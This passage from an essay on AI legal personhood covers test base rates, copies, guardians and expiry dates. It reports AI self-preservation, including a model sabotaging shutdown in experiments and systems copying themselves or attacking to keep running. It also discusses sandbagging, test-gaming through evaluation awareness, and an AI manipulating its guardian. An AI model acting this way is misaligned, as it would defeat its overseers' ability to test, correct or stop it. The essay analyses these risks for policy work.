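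Evidence of conduct can also mislead investigators. Arbel and colleagues imagine a person who bypasses one AI system's safeguards and has it hijack home networks. The system starts fifteen copies of a second model to help, which lure an innocent Claude into a trap. The logs might show only that something calling itself Claude had approved the intrusion.

### What one positive test proves

Even a good test will flag more safe AI systems than dangerous ones if dangerous ones are rare. As an invented example, suppose 1 percent of 10,000 systems are dangerous, and a test catches 90 percent of the dangerous systems but wrongly flags 5 percent of the safe ones. It would flag 90 dangerous systems and 495 safe ones.

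| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged systems, about 15 percent, are dangerous. The test flags 5.5 safe systems for every dangerous one it catches.

Suspending all 585 systems would still be worthwhile if stopping one dangerous system prevents more than 5.5 times as much harm as stopping a safe one causes. An attack on a power grid easily exceeds that ratio when stopping a safe system means losing a week's work.

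Deletion is much harder to justify than suspension, because its only added benefit is preventing the harm that suspension would miss. If suspension prevents 99 percent of the harm, the authorities would be destroying 495 safe systems to remove the last 1 percent of the risk from 90 dangerous ones. Deletion would then be worthwhile only if the harm from one dangerous system exceeded 550 times the value of a safe one. A 15 percent chance of danger also falls well short of what courts require for a final decision, since even an ordinary civil claim has to be more likely true than not.

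Suspension gives the regulator time for a second test. If that test has the same error rates as the first, and its mistakes are independent of the first test's, it will flag 81 of the 90 dangerous systems and about 25 of the 495 safe ones. About 77 percent of the systems that fail both tests will then be dangerous. The second test will also clear nine dangerous systems, in addition to the ten the first test missed. Independence is a strong assumption, though. If the first test flagged the port scheduler because its routine backups looked like escape attempts, a similar test will probably flag it for the same reason.

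The result depends heavily on which systems the regulator tests. If it tested only systems that had already done something suspicious, and 20 percent of those were dangerous, about 82 percent of the systems it flagged after a single test would be dangerous. Suspicious conduct is therefore useful evidence even when it proves little by itself.

Alexander and Simon accept that using probabilities to identify dangerous AI persons may be the most controversial part of their scheme. They cite precedents such as the COMPAS program, which scores people's risk of reoffending; a Chicago system that predicted who would be involved in violent crime; and no-fly lists. These precedents show that governments act on predictions about people, but they support suspension at most, because none of them authorises anyone to destroy the person flagged.

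### How reliable are today's tests?

Nobody knows the real values of the three percentages in the example, because few systems have caused serious harm so far and developers cannot count the dangers their tests missed.

OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may occasionally raise false alarms and stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work that seems unrelated to cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that ChatGPT users may be able to review the flagged action, whereas a task running through OpenAI's API will stop. A system like the port scheduler, which runs for months with nobody watching each step, would be especially exposed to such errors.

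Small details of a test can also change its result. In an experiment described by Arbel and colleagues, the AI safety group Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. The model resisted less when Palisade reworded its instruction to accept shutdown, so that the wording referred to the computer and not to o3 itself. A regulator would have to decide which result better reflected the model's behaviour in real use.

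A more basic problem is evaluation awareness, a system's ability to tell that it is being tested. Developers now study this routinely. Anthropic's testing report for Claude Opus 4.5, the *System Card* (2025), lists it among the subjects investigated. Recent models can often recognise an artificial scenario, and some behave better when they do, so good conduct in a test is weak evidence about conduct elsewhere. Bad conduct is ambiguous too, because a system may break a rule after concluding that the scenario is not real.

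Developers also revise their judgements later. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic refers to its "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model but thought the process behind such decisions was "breaking down". A regulator that used the same tests would inherit their weaknesses.

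### Rewarding systems that hide their abilities

If a regulator withdrew a system's rights whenever a test showed that it could break into hardened computers, a capable system could keep its rights by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. Salib's warning about safety tests that lead only to release or shutdown applies here too.

Sandbagging can spread without any system planning it. A developer that wants its models to have rights might retrain each one until it passes a test for dangerous abilities. Some of the models that pass will have lost the dangerous ability, but others may have learned to recognise the test and underperform on it.

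In the earlier example, if concealment cut the share of dangerous systems caught from 90 to 30 percent, a system that passed would still have a 0.74 percent chance of being dangerous, only slightly below the 1 percent chance before testing. The test would still flag 495 safe systems, and only about 6 percent of the flagged systems would be dangerous.

Lawmakers could try to encourage disclosure by treating a disclosed ability more leniently than a hidden one. If investigators have a 25 percent chance of discovering a hidden ability, the penalty for hiding it must be more than four times the loss from disclosing it. Such a penalty is feasible if a system that discloses an ability loses only some of its internet access. If disclosure leads to deletion, no penalty can be four times worse, so the system always does better by hiding the ability. Alexander and Simon leave open how to punish an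 AI person that breaks its promise to report itself, and call the question urgent.

Investigators would also have to determine whether an AI lacks a dangerous ability or is hiding it. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz writes that the model is less formidable at cyber offence and biological threats partly because Anthropic avoided the relevant training. Avoiding that training is a legitimate way to stay below a threshold, but the resulting low scores look just like those of a model that is deliberately underperforming. Inspecting the weights would not settle the matter because, as Arbel and colleagues point out, nobody has much idea what the billions of numbers mean. Testers could briefly train a copy on the task, since a hidden ability may surface faster than a new one would develop. But the copy might also have rights, including a right not to be altered.

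### Which copies should a finding cover?

Suppose ports around the world run copies of the same AI scheduler, each with its own instructions and memory. If the copy in Rotterdam tries to escape, the regulator has to decide whether to suspend the others too. Arbel and colleagues note that SB 53 requires developers to assess the risk that a model will evade human control, but doesn't specify how to attribute the evasion when the model runs as millions of copies.

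Arbel and colleagues use imaginary twins, Anna and Betty, to show why it is hard to decide which AI system to punish. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If both are happy as long as one of them succeeds, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes and take the punishment while Betty carries on. To deter Betty, the law has to punish her alone in the first case and both twins in the second. Arbel and colleagues conclude that the law must group AI systems by the goals they share.

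Under that rule, the regulator should suspend every scheduler if they all want the world's ports to run a certain way and don't care which of them achieves it. If each cares only about its own port, suspending the rest would punish the innocent. The regulator may not be able to tell which is true. In Palisade's experiment, models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when the researchers told them that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that some models' self-interest extends to their copies. The evidence is weak, because the warning may only have made shutdown sound more serious.

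The twins illustrate deterrence, but suspension is mainly meant to prevent harm, so the weights matter as well as the goals. Copies with the same weights have much the same abilities, so a finding about ability should cover every copy with similar tools and access. A finding about conduct is harder to extend, because the Rotterdam copy may have acted on a strange instruction that no other copy received, or because of training they all share. The regulator could suspend all the copies for a few days and restart the others once engineers had traced the cause, although stopping every port at once might do serious harm.

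Developers already use findings about one model to assess another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 bases its overall conclusion on a comparison with the company's most capable model, and the cards for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 make similar comparisons. Such comparisons are a better guide to a model's ability than to its conduct. Astra was more capable than Sol but did not act on the bait. Sonnet 5 was less capable than Anthropic's largest models, yet the company judged its alignment risk higher than that of earlier Sonnet models, though still very low.

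A finding of dangerous ability could apply to later versions until a new test contradicted it, but a finding of dangerous conduct would need fresh evidence after substantial retraining. A trivial update should not count as substantial retraining, because a developer could then end a suspension just by releasing a new version.

The same weights can also run in very different products. On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) added a section to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. An always-on agent has more chances to cause harm than a chatbot, so a finding of danger should specify the tools, access and safeguards as well as the weights.

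To avoid counting copies, Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that people own and AI systems run. Every act on its behalf would need a digital certificate, and the managing AI could give each helper a limited permission, such as authority to spend up to $100. After a wrongful act, investigators could trace the permission behind it, and a court could take the A-corp's assets or dissolve it without deciding how many AIs were inside. The managing AI would have good reason to give broad permissions only to systems that shared its goals, because others might spend the money on their own projects. A-corps whose managing AIs chose badly would run out of money. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to behave much like single agents, each with a coherent set of goals.

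This works for fines and the loss of particular permissions, but less well when an AI is found to have a dangerous ability. Two unrelated A-corps could run the same weights, so dissolving one would leave the other untouched. Dissolution would not stop the software either. Arbel and colleagues argue that a copy without an A-corp would struggle to buy computing power, since sellers would prefer customers they could hold to a contract. That might hold back an ordinary runaway program, but a system that could break into well-defended computers might not need to buy computing power.

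## Can an AI hold rights only through a guardian?

A system that the authorities have already switched off cannot contest a finding that it is dangerous, so someone else must. Alexander and Simon's designated agent would speak for the system at its suspension hearing. A guardian would have a much larger role, exercising the system's rights every day, whether or not anyone wanted to shut it down. The system could not exercise those rights without the guardian.

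The law has long let one person exercise a right on behalf of another who holds it. A six-year-old who inherits a house owns it, but she cannot sign a lease, so her guardian finds a tenant, collects the rent and sues if the tenant stops paying. The rent belongs to the child, and a guardian who spends it on himself has to pay it back. A trust is slightly different because the trustee legally owns the property but must use it for someone else's benefit.

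Guardianship appeals to people who want to keep an off-switch because an AI with a guardian could not hire its own lawyers and fight a shutdown for years. Every legal objection would have to come from a human or a small committee, and the legislature could decide who that was.

### Solum's AI trustee

Solum (1992), in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, asked the reverse question, whether an AI could look after property for people. He imagined three stages. At first, a program helps a human trustee invest money and pay beneficiaries. Then people who set up trusts start requiring the trustee to follow the program's investment advice, perhaps because trusts do worse when the human overrides it. Finally, someone sets up a trust without a human trustee, to save the fee or avoid the risk of embezzlement.

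A program acting as trustee might handle routine work well but have trouble with unexpected events. Solum borrows a textbook example in which a trustee has instructions to buy Imperial Russian bonds and a revolution makes them worthless. He imagines the software buying more because the price has fallen. Lawsuits would also be hard, because the program would have to judge whether to settle and whether its own lawyers were wasting the trust's money.

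Several of Solum's remedies rely on a human. A human could take over as trustee until the litigation ended, or a court could appoint a guardian ad litem, who represents someone in a single case. The person setting up the trust could also name an adviser whose consent the program would need in a crisis. He found a 1939 Kentucky case in which a human trustee had such an adviser.

A colleague objected that whoever makes the hard decisions is the real trustee. Solum replied with the example of a friend who manages a simple trust for your children, on the understanding that a lawyer will replace her if anyone sues. If nobody ever sues, it would be odd to say that the real trustee was some unknown lawyer who never did anything. Solum would say the same of an AI that ran thousands of trusts and needed a human for only a few.

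His answer is convincing for trusts, most of which never get into trouble, but less convincing for a right against shutdown. If the port scheduler made ten thousand contracts by itself and its guardian stepped in only when somebody proposed to switch it off, the scheduler would be the real holder of its contract rights. But its right against shutdown would matter only once the guardian had taken over.

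In Solum's other scenario, an AI claims rights for its own sake. It argues that the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery in the United States, forbids anyone to own it, and a lawyer sues its owner on its behalf. But Solum notes, while discussing the AI trustee, that an AI can make an agreement with a lawyer only if the law treats it as a legal person. The first AI to sue for personhood would therefore have nobody with clear authority to represent it. A court might solve this by appointing a guardian for the case without deciding whether the AI is a person. Solum also points out that infants and insane people have some constitutional rights without the usual legal liabilities, so a being can have rights even if it can't manage its own affairs.

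### Direct proposals for AI guardians

Proposals for AI guardians are hard to count because writers call them different things. At least three come close:

- Solum's guardian ad litem would represent an AI trustee in one lawsuit, mainly to protect the beneficiaries' money.
- Alexander and Simon's designated agent would represent an AI person in a dispute about its suspension.
- The informal contractor proposal would have an independent body hold an AI's weights and control changes to them, but the same body would also police the AI.

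None of these gives anyone general authority to exercise an AI's rights for its benefit. Alexander and colleagues consider but reject a "guardianship model", in which the officers of a company set up for an AI would have to listen to it and comply with its requests. The practical evidence about guardians for nonhumans comes from cases involving rivers and gods.

### Guardians for rivers and gods

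| | Whanganui River, New Zealand | Ganges and Yamuna, India | Hindu family deity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the guardian? | Māori tribes and the government, jointly | A court, which chose serving officials | The founder of the endowment, or family succession; a court can add an independent representative |
| Who pays? | A fund from the settlement, with administrative help from a tribal trust | The public bodies that employ the officials | The deity's endowment |
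| Who can challenge the guardian? | The Auditor-General on the accounts, and presumably the courts on decisions | The state government appealed against the whole arrangement | Other managers, worshippers or the independent representative |

New Zealand Parliament's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* separates holding a right from exercising it more clearly than either Indian model. It makes the river, "from the mountains to the sea", a legal person called Te Awa Tupua. A two-person office called Te Pou Tupua exercises the river's rights and is responsible for its liabilities. Te Tari Whakatau's *Whanganui Iwi (River Settlement)*, a government summary, calls the office the river's "human face". The iwi (tribes) with interests in the river nominate one member, and the environment minister nominates the other. Each side must tell the other whom it is considering and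 invite comments before they jointly make both appointments.

RNZ's *Crown and iwi appoint new ‘face and voice’ of Whanganui River* reports that the minister and the tribal trust named Keria Ponga to replace Dame Tariana Turia, one of the river's first two guardians, who had stepped down. Ponga joined Turama Hawira, who had served since 2017, and the trust's chair expected the pair to speak for the river for the next three years.

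The guardians must act in the river's interests, and they are not personally liable for what they do in good faith. Their powers are limited. They may not sell or mortgage the parts of the riverbed that the Act transferred to the river, but they can grant leases of less than 35 years. People may need the guardians' consent to use the riverbed, but not to take, dam or divert the water. The authority that decides on an application may treat the guardians as an affected party and hear their views. It must take account of the river's status and explain in writing how it did so, but it keeps its discretion. Permits that existed before the Act remain valid.

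Commercial users of the river are also represented. Genesis Energy, an electricity company, appoints one member of the group of up to 17 that draws up a strategy for the river, but it has no part in appointing the guardians.

In March 2017 the High Court of Uttarakhand, a Himalayan state in India, declared the Ganges and the Yamuna legal persons without any legislation to that effect. The case had begun as a complaint about encroachment on public land. The court named three officials to act in the place of a parent to the rivers, alongside their existing jobs: the director of the national programme to clean up the Ganges, the state's chief secretary and its advocate general. The state government appealed, arguing that the rivers also run through other states, where its officials have no authority, and that flood victims might sue the chief secretary for damages. The Supreme Court stayed the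 order in July.

So the government that had to supply two of the guardians went to court to avoid the task. New Zealand's Parliament had already addressed the fear of lawsuits by protecting its guardians from personal liability. New Zealand's government had also agreed the arrangement beforehand with Whanganui Iwi, one of the tribal groups that nominate a guardian.

Hindu deities have a much longer legal history. Indian courts accept that a deity can own property, which a manager called a shebait runs on its behalf. The person who endows the temple or shrine usually chooses the shebait, and the office often passes down through a family. In *Mullick v. Mullick* (1925), the shebaits of a family idol disagreed about whether one of them could take it to his own house when his turn of worship came. The Privy Council in London, then the final court of appeal for British India, decided that none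 of them could be relied on to speak for the idol. It sent the case back so that the idol could appear through a disinterested next friend, a person appointed to conduct a case for a party who cannot.

Later Indian law also allows outsiders to act for a deity. In 1967 the Supreme Court of India let a worshipper sue on behalf of a deity whose manager had improperly disposed of its land. A deity therefore still has a remedy when its manager is absent or dishonest, but a worshipper can also start a lawsuit the manager does not want.

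### Who could consent to a shutdown?

Suppose the port scheduler has a right not to be switched off, which only its guardian can exercise, and the engineers have just caught it trying to copy itself. The guardian could consent to a suspension, oppose it before it happens, or go to court afterwards to have the scheduler restarted.

Consent is the most useful of these to people who want to preserve the power to shut systems down. A tenant can waive his right to notice, and if the guardian has a similar power, the engineers could phone her for consent and lawfully suspend the scheduler without proving that it was dangerous. They would need a safety exception only if she refused or could not be reached. But whoever controls the guardian would also control the right, so the choice of guardian matters a great deal.

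#### The developer as guardian

The company that built the scheduler knows it best and can afford the work. But the company would consent to any suspension it proposed, so the right would not protect the scheduler from the company. If the company wanted to delete the scheduler to save on storage, nobody with authority would object.

The company's interests change when somebody else wants the shutdown. If a regulator ordered the scheduler off while it was earning the company $2 million a month, the company, as guardian, could sue in the scheduler's name, arguing that the order violates the scheduler's right to continue. A right meant to protect the AI from its owner would then be used to protect the owner's income. When a manager had a personal stake, the Privy Council's solution was to appoint somebody disinterested. A court could do the same here, but a judge would first have to notice the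 conflict and find a replacement, which could take weeks.

#### A state agency as guardian

An agency has no revenue to protect, so it could oppose a developer that wanted to delete a system for its own convenience. It is less likely to oppose the government. If the transport ministry were both the scheduler's guardian and the body that ordered the shutdown, it would need only its own permission.

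Courts have sometimes accepted something close to this for people. In *Parham v. J.R.* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that parents could admit a child to a state mental hospital without a court hearing, as long as a neutral person, such as a doctor at the hospital, checked that the child needed to be there. The Court did not require a fuller procedure for one child in the case who was in the care of a state agency. Its reasoning relied mainly on the neutral check. An AI scheme that relied on an agency's consent would need an equivalent, perhaps an engineer from outside the government who examined the evidence before the agency could agree to a long suspension.

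The Indian river orders point to another weakness of guardianship. Officials have little reason to be good guardians if they never asked for the role, have no budget for it and fear being sued. An agency might consent to every shutdown to avoid trouble, or refuse them all if it expected blame for wrongly stopping a port.

#### An independent trust as guardian

A trust with its own money could consent, oppose or sue with the fewest conflicts of interest, though the way it was paid could still create some. If it kept 2 percent of what the scheduler earned, and the scheduler earned $2 million a month, a six-month suspension would cost the trust $240,000, giving it a financial reason to fight shutdowns that it ought to accept. A fixed payment from the developer before the scheduler starts work would avoid this, since the amount wouldn't depend on whether the scheduler was running.

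The trust would also depend on the operator for evidence, which holds the logs of what the scheduler did. Unless the law entitled the trust to see those logs promptly, it would have to take the engineers' word or oppose the shutdown without evidence.

A trust that represents every copy of a scheduler could face a conflict of interest. If the copy in Rotterdam tries to escape, the best defence for the others may be that it received a strange instruction and they did not. The trust cannot make that argument without harming the Rotterdam copy, which it also represents. A court could appoint a separate next friend for that copy, but doing this for every copy would bring back the large number of hearings that Brakel fears.

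#### What should a guardian be unable to do?

A drafter could use the Whanganui settlement as a model for dividing these powers. The river's guardians cannot veto the use of its water, so a company can draw water over their objection if the authority allows it. A statute could likewise let an operator suspend an AI at once but require it to inform the guardian, who could then demand reasons and sue for a restart. Deletion could follow a different rule, modeled on the ban on selling the riverbed. The guardian could not authorize deletion, and only a court could order it.

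Limiting the guardian's powers would let people shut the system down quickly and stop a careless or corrupt guardian from giving away the one thing nobody could restore. Whanganui Iwi agreed to guardians with limited powers in a settlement that also included an apology from the Crown and the transfer of the Crown's parts of the riverbed to the river, but an AI might get nothing comparable. If a guardian can never prevent a suspension, the system's protection depends entirely on what happens afterwards, including whether the guardian has the money and stamina to sue for years while the system is off.

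### Whose rights would they be?

Alexander and colleagues object that guardianship on the river model would leave the AI an object. They contrast an AI with a grandfather who runs an art supply business. He can control the business, which is a separate legal person, because he was already a person himself. If a legislature created a legal person to look after an AI's interests, the AI could not control it, because the AI would not be a person. That legal person's officers might have to listen to the AI, but the law does not treat an object's output as speech, so it is unclear what listening would mean in court. The rights would belong to the organisation, and the state could alter or abolish them as it can any company's rights.

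They also think the comparison with rivers fails because, unlike an AI, a river makes no requests, and nobody wants to marry it or free it from bondage. The Whanganui tribes knew from generations of custom what caring for the river required, but nobody has a comparable tradition of caring for software.

They treat the legal person in the Whanganui settlement as a body of people with duties concerning the river, but the Act makes the river itself the person and creates the guardians' office separately. The Act merges the two only for tax, counting any income of the river as the office's income. Their objection still holds, because the river cannot dismiss its guardians or complain about them, and a capable AI might want to do both.

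Solum suggests that a company's rights may be no more than a placeholder for its shareholders' rights, because taking the company's property hurts the shareholders. For any AI guardianship, we can therefore make the worry about control more precise by asking who loses when somebody violates the right. If the developer is the guardian and keeps the scheduler's earnings, the developer loses, and the right is probably the developer's in practice. If an independent trust holds the earnings and can spend them only on the scheduler's storage, security and legal costs, it is harder to identify a human who benefits.

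People who share Bengio's fears would reply that guardianship is meant to keep humans in control. They want somebody other than the AI to decide whether to contest a shutdown, and they may not much mind if this makes the right worth less to the AI. Their reply is weaker against an AI that resists shutdown outside court, because guardianship stops a system from filing its own claim but not from copying itself to another computer.

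Guardians might also fail to make their own decisions. A guardian may spend years in daily conversation with a system that is cleverer than she is and has an incentive to influence her, because its survival depends on her opinion. She might end up arguing whatever it prompted her to argue. It would help to have short terms of office and two guardians chosen by different bodies, as the Whanganui arrangement does. A ban on gifts from the AI would also be sensible.

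Alexander and colleagues add an argument from safety. If people grant rights partly to give AI systems a reason to cooperate, the systems will presumably prefer irrevocable rights of their own to revocable rights held by their controllers. That seems right when the guardian is the developer, but it is less clear when the guardian is independent. A suspended system cannot enforce its rights, however secure they are, so it needs somebody who is able to act, solvent and legally bound to demand its restart. A system deciding whether to submit to suspension might therefore have more confidence in a well-funded trust with a duty to sue than in an irrevocable right with nobody to enforce it.

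Alexander and colleagues describe one small attempt to keep a promise to an AI, a pilot in which Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish offered Claude a financial incentive and then donated money to a charity of its "choosing". The payment depended on their good faith, since Claude could not own the money or sue for it. A trustee with a legal duty to make the payment would have made the promise more reliable without requiring anyone to recognise Claude as a person.

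### A guardian for a being that can speak

Unlike a river, an AI that qualified as a natural person would have opinions that a guardian could override, and human rights law has come to oppose guardians overriding the wishes of adults. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities provides that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life. Legal capacity includes both the ability to hold rights and the ability to exercise them, which guardianship separates.

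The committee that monitors the convention said in its General Comment No. 1 (2014) that the convention requires states to abolish substitute decision-making, in which someone else can make decisions for a person against her will, based on what others believe is in her best interests. States should replace it with supported decision-making, in which helpers explain the choices and communicate the decision, but the person makes it herself. If nobody can discover what she wants even after serious effort, the helpers should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences.

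Many governments have not gone that far. Australia, Canada, Norway and Ireland, among others, formally declared that they understood the convention to allow substitute decision-making in some circumstances. The first three made their declarations when they ratified, before the committee published its comment, but Ireland ratified in 2018, knowing the committee's view. General comments carry authority but do not bind states as the treaty does, and guardianship of adults remains common.

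The convention protects only human beings, so it would not stop a legislature from putting an AI under permanent guardianship. But its reasoning makes guardianship hard to defend for anyone who accepts that an AI is a natural person. The usual defence of guardianship is that the person cannot understand or communicate the decision, but the port scheduler might understand its own suspension better than its guardian did. People would really be giving it a guardian because they feared what it might do with full control of its rights. That fear can justify quarantine, which lasts as long as the danger and comes with a hearing. Guardianship would also take away the scheduler's say over its contracts and property, before anyone had found it dangerous.

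For centuries, English and American law similarly kept married women, however competent, from making most contracts or suing without their husbands. The 1959 American summary of trust law that Solum relies on still had a section confirming that a married woman could be a trustee. Alexander and colleagues cite the old legal status of women, children and indigenous people as examples of incoherent arrangements that later law corrected.

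Supported decision-making would suit a competent AI better than guardianship. The AI would decide whether to contest a suspension and on what grounds, and a human representative would file the papers and speak for it while it was off. People could no longer drop an objection on its behalf, but they could still shut it down, provided that engineers could suspend it before the objection was heard. An AI that objected to everything could still waste a lot of court time. A legislature could require such an AI to get a judge's permission before filing, as it does with people who sue too often.

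A representative who follows an AI's wishes has to know what they are. Solum imagines a device with a red button marked "Obey" that overrides an AI's will, and concludes that a person fitted with one would have lost an important capacity. Retraining can have a similar effect that is harder to notice. A developer that expected a dispute could train the scheduler to welcome suspension, and a representative who followed its wishes would then never object to one. The representative would need a record of the scheduler's preferences from before the retraining, such as the interviews that Anthropic now conducts before it retires a model, and the developer would have to be unable to edit that record.

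## What would an expiry date on AI rights do?

Under a sunset clause, an AI's rights, and a guardian's power to exercise them, would end on a set date unless lawmakers voted to renew the rights. Such a clause should appeal to people who share Suleyman's fear that nobody could ever take AI rights back, because the rights would end without a repeal or proof that any system was dangerous.

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a proposal for an expiry date on AI rights. The closest is the ten-year limit that The Regulatory Review suggests for state bans on AI personhood, modelled on the reauthorisations of the PATRIOT Act and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. That limit would work in the opposite direction, because if the legislature deadlocked, the ban would lapse and courts would be free to recognise an AI as a person. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post on the Effective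 Altruism Forum, argues that lawmakers should for now avoid any lasting decision about AI personhood. That is a reason to make grants of rights temporary as well as bans. Other arguments for and against have to come from research on temporary laws and from what happened to some of them.

### Who gains when lawmakers cannot agree?

In *Temporary Legislation*, Gersen (2007) argues that temporary and permanent laws differ only in what happens if the legislature does nothing. This difference matters a great deal because passing a law takes so much effort. In the first US Congress, Elbridge Gerry supported an expiry date for a tax law because, without one, the president or a single house could block its repeal.

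If the port scheduler's rights were permanent, one house of Congress could keep them in force by blocking repeal, but if they had an expiry date, one house could end them by blocking renewal. Lawmakers could also put the expiry date on the power to shut the scheduler down, or require a review without setting an expiry date.

| What the law provides | Result of a deadlock | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
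| The rights expire unless renewed | The scheduler is ordinary property again, and its owner may delete it | People who want an unrestricted off-switch |
| The shutdown power expires unless renewed | The rights continue, and officials can no longer override them | The scheduler, and anyone who profits from keeping it running |
| Lawmakers must review the law, but nothing expires | The rights and the shutdown power both continue | Whoever the existing law favours |

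There is a reasonable argument for putting the expiry date on the shutdown power. The US Constitution lets Congress fund an army for at most two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended this rule because it would force lawmakers to debate the army in public and give the opposition regular chances to warn of abuse. Someone who feared that officials would misuse an off-switch could defend an expiry date on that power for the same reasons.

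But if a deadlock stops Congress from funding an army in March, it can usually approve the money in April. If a deadlock let the shutdown power lapse while the scheduler was copying itself to other computers, a vote a month later might be too late. The approaching date would also give officials a reason to switch off systems they had doubts about while they still could. It would be safer to keep a permanent power to suspend systems in an emergency and put the expiry date only on the power to keep them off for years.

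A deadlock over renewal could also do permanent damage if the owner deleted the scheduler once its rights expired. A drafter could avoid this by letting the scheduler's contract rights expire but not its protection against deletion.

Compulsory review carries neither risk, but lawmakers can easily ignore its findings. The United Kingdom has a standing committee that advises Parliament on animal sentience as the science develops, and a similar body could report on AI. Its reports might inform a debate, but lawmakers would not have to vote.

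It is unclear whether an expiry date would make lawmakers think harder. Gersen believes that temporary laws let lawmakers use new information and suit newly recognised risks, which include AI. But he admits that renewal debates could be less careful than the original one. In *Lasting Legislation*, Kysar (2011) denies that expiry dates tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

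*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* gives a more specific reason for doubt. It models renewal votes and finds that renewal depends on whether certain key legislators could accept the permanent law that would otherwise apply, not on the temporary policy itself. In the scheduler's case, the permanent law lets a company own it outright. If the legislators with the deciding votes were content with that, ten years of good conduct by the scheduler would not get its rights renewed.

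Renewals also attract political spending. Gersen notes that expiry dates affect how well concentrated interests can lobby lawmakers and how much lawmakers can extract from them. If AI systems could own property, every renewal would give them a reason to spend their wealth on politics, which Harari fears.

### Why a known date could cause trouble early

In Salib and Goldstein's trade model, each deal gives both sides a payoff of 3, while a successful attack gives the attacker a one-time payoff of 5,000. They note that peace emerges only if the game has no predetermined end. A sunset clause on AI rights would set such an end, so in this model it would prevent peace from emerging.

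Suppose the scheduler would keep its past earnings if it attacked, so only future trade restrains it, and that it expects to earn nothing after its rights expire. With 1,667 rounds left, future trade is worth 5,001, and the scheduler prefers to keep trading. With 1,666 left, future trade is worth 4,998, and it does better by attacking.

If the scheduler makes one deal a day, it reaches that point about four years and seven months before the expiry date, so a ten-year right would keep the peace for less than five and a half years. If it makes one deal a week, ten years allows only 520 deals, worth 1,560 in total, and the scheduler would prefer to attack from the first day.

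People can make the same calculation, which makes the problem worse. Suppose both sides expect to fight in a particular round, which would earn them 1,000 each. In the round before, either side can trade once more and then fight, for a total of 1,003, or attack immediately and get 5,000. Both would therefore rather attack one round earlier. But once both expect a fight in that round, the same reasoning applies to the round before it, and so on back to the first day, however distant the expiry date is.

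This second result is fragile because it requires each side to be certain of the date, the payoffs and the other side's reasoning. In laboratory experiments, people often keep cooperating until shortly before a known last round. The 1,667-round threshold is harder to dismiss because the scheduler can calculate it without guessing what anyone else is thinking.

The expiry date would also reduce the gains from trade before it arrived. A shipping line would hesitate to sign a five-year contract with an AI scheduler that might lose the right to make contracts in two years. A grace period would let the scheduler wind up its business and settle its debts, but in the model it only moves the last round later.

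### Would rolling renewal solve the problem?

If lawmakers can keep renewing the rights, nobody knows which round will be the last. The scheduler can then weigh the risk that its rights will end against the gains from trade, much as it would weigh the risk of revocation.

Its incentive to attack is strongest just before a renewal vote, when it has used up the current term. Let *N* be the number of rounds in a term and *r* the chance that each vote succeeds. The scheduler can expect *r*/(1 − *r*) further terms, so it prefers trade only if

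3*N* × *r*/(1 − *r*) > 5,000.

| Length of each term | Lowest acceptable chance of renewal, one deal a day | Lowest acceptable chance of renewal, one deal a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 82% | 97% |
| 18 months | 75% | 96% |
| 10 years | 31% | 76% |

Long terms can work with less reliable lawmakers because each successful vote secures more trade. But long terms also commit people for longer, and a legislature with doubts about AI rights would probably prefer a short term, which is the arrangement most likely to fail.

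Lawmakers could instead renew the rights early. Suppose the scheduler starts with ten years of rights, and Congress votes every year to add another. If one vote fails, the scheduler still has nine years left, worth 9,855 at a deal a day, and can wait for the next vote. Congress could miss five votes in a row before trade became worth less than an attack, which would give both sides time to settle a dispute. But people who wanted the rights to end would have to wait nearly ten years, so the sunset clause would give them little more than an ordinary repeal with long notice.

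All this assumes that the scheduler can estimate the chance of renewal. The history of temporary laws suggests that this would be difficult.

### How renewal becomes routine

Expiry dates do sometimes take effect. Gersen contrasts two controversial American laws whose expiry dates fell close together. Congress let a ten-year ban on certain assault weapons lapse in 2004, despite proposals to make it permanent. It briefly extended the PATRIOT Act's temporary powers in late 2005, then renewed most of them in March 2006.

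Section 5 of the Voting Rights Act shows how renewal can become a habit. The 1965 provision required certain states and counties, mostly in the South, to get federal approval before changing their voting rules. It was set to expire after five years, but Congress renewed it for five more in 1970, seven in 1975, and 25 in both 1982 and 2006. The Senate passed the 2006 renewal by 98 votes to 0.

The Section 5 requirement never expired, but Congress did not update the formula that decided which places it covered. Lawmakers kept the formula unchanged in 1982 and 2006, although it used voting data from 1964, 1968 and 1972. In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Supreme Court struck the formula down by five votes to four because it no longer reflected current conditions. Section 5 remained law but applied almost nowhere. Congress could have restored it by passing a new formula, but had not done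 so by December 2026.

Deadlock over new terms did not threaten Section 5 as long as Congress could agree to renew the old ones. After 2013, protecting voters in the same way required lawmakers to agree on something new, and they could not. AI rights could follow the same course. If a legislature granted rights to systems that passed a particular set of safety tests and then renewed the law every ten years without changing the tests, they would soon be designed for systems that nobody ran any more. *Shelby County* concerned federal power over the states, so it would not control a case about AI, but it does show that legislators may renew a law almost unanimously with little review of the evidence.

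### How Temporary Protected Status ended

Temporary Protected Status (TPS) shows how suddenly routine renewals can stop. Congress created it in 1990 so that people already in the United States could stay and work there if war, disaster or other extraordinary conditions made it unsafe to go home. Before that, the government had let people from at least 14 countries stay at its discretion, and critics complained that it had no proper standards for doing so.

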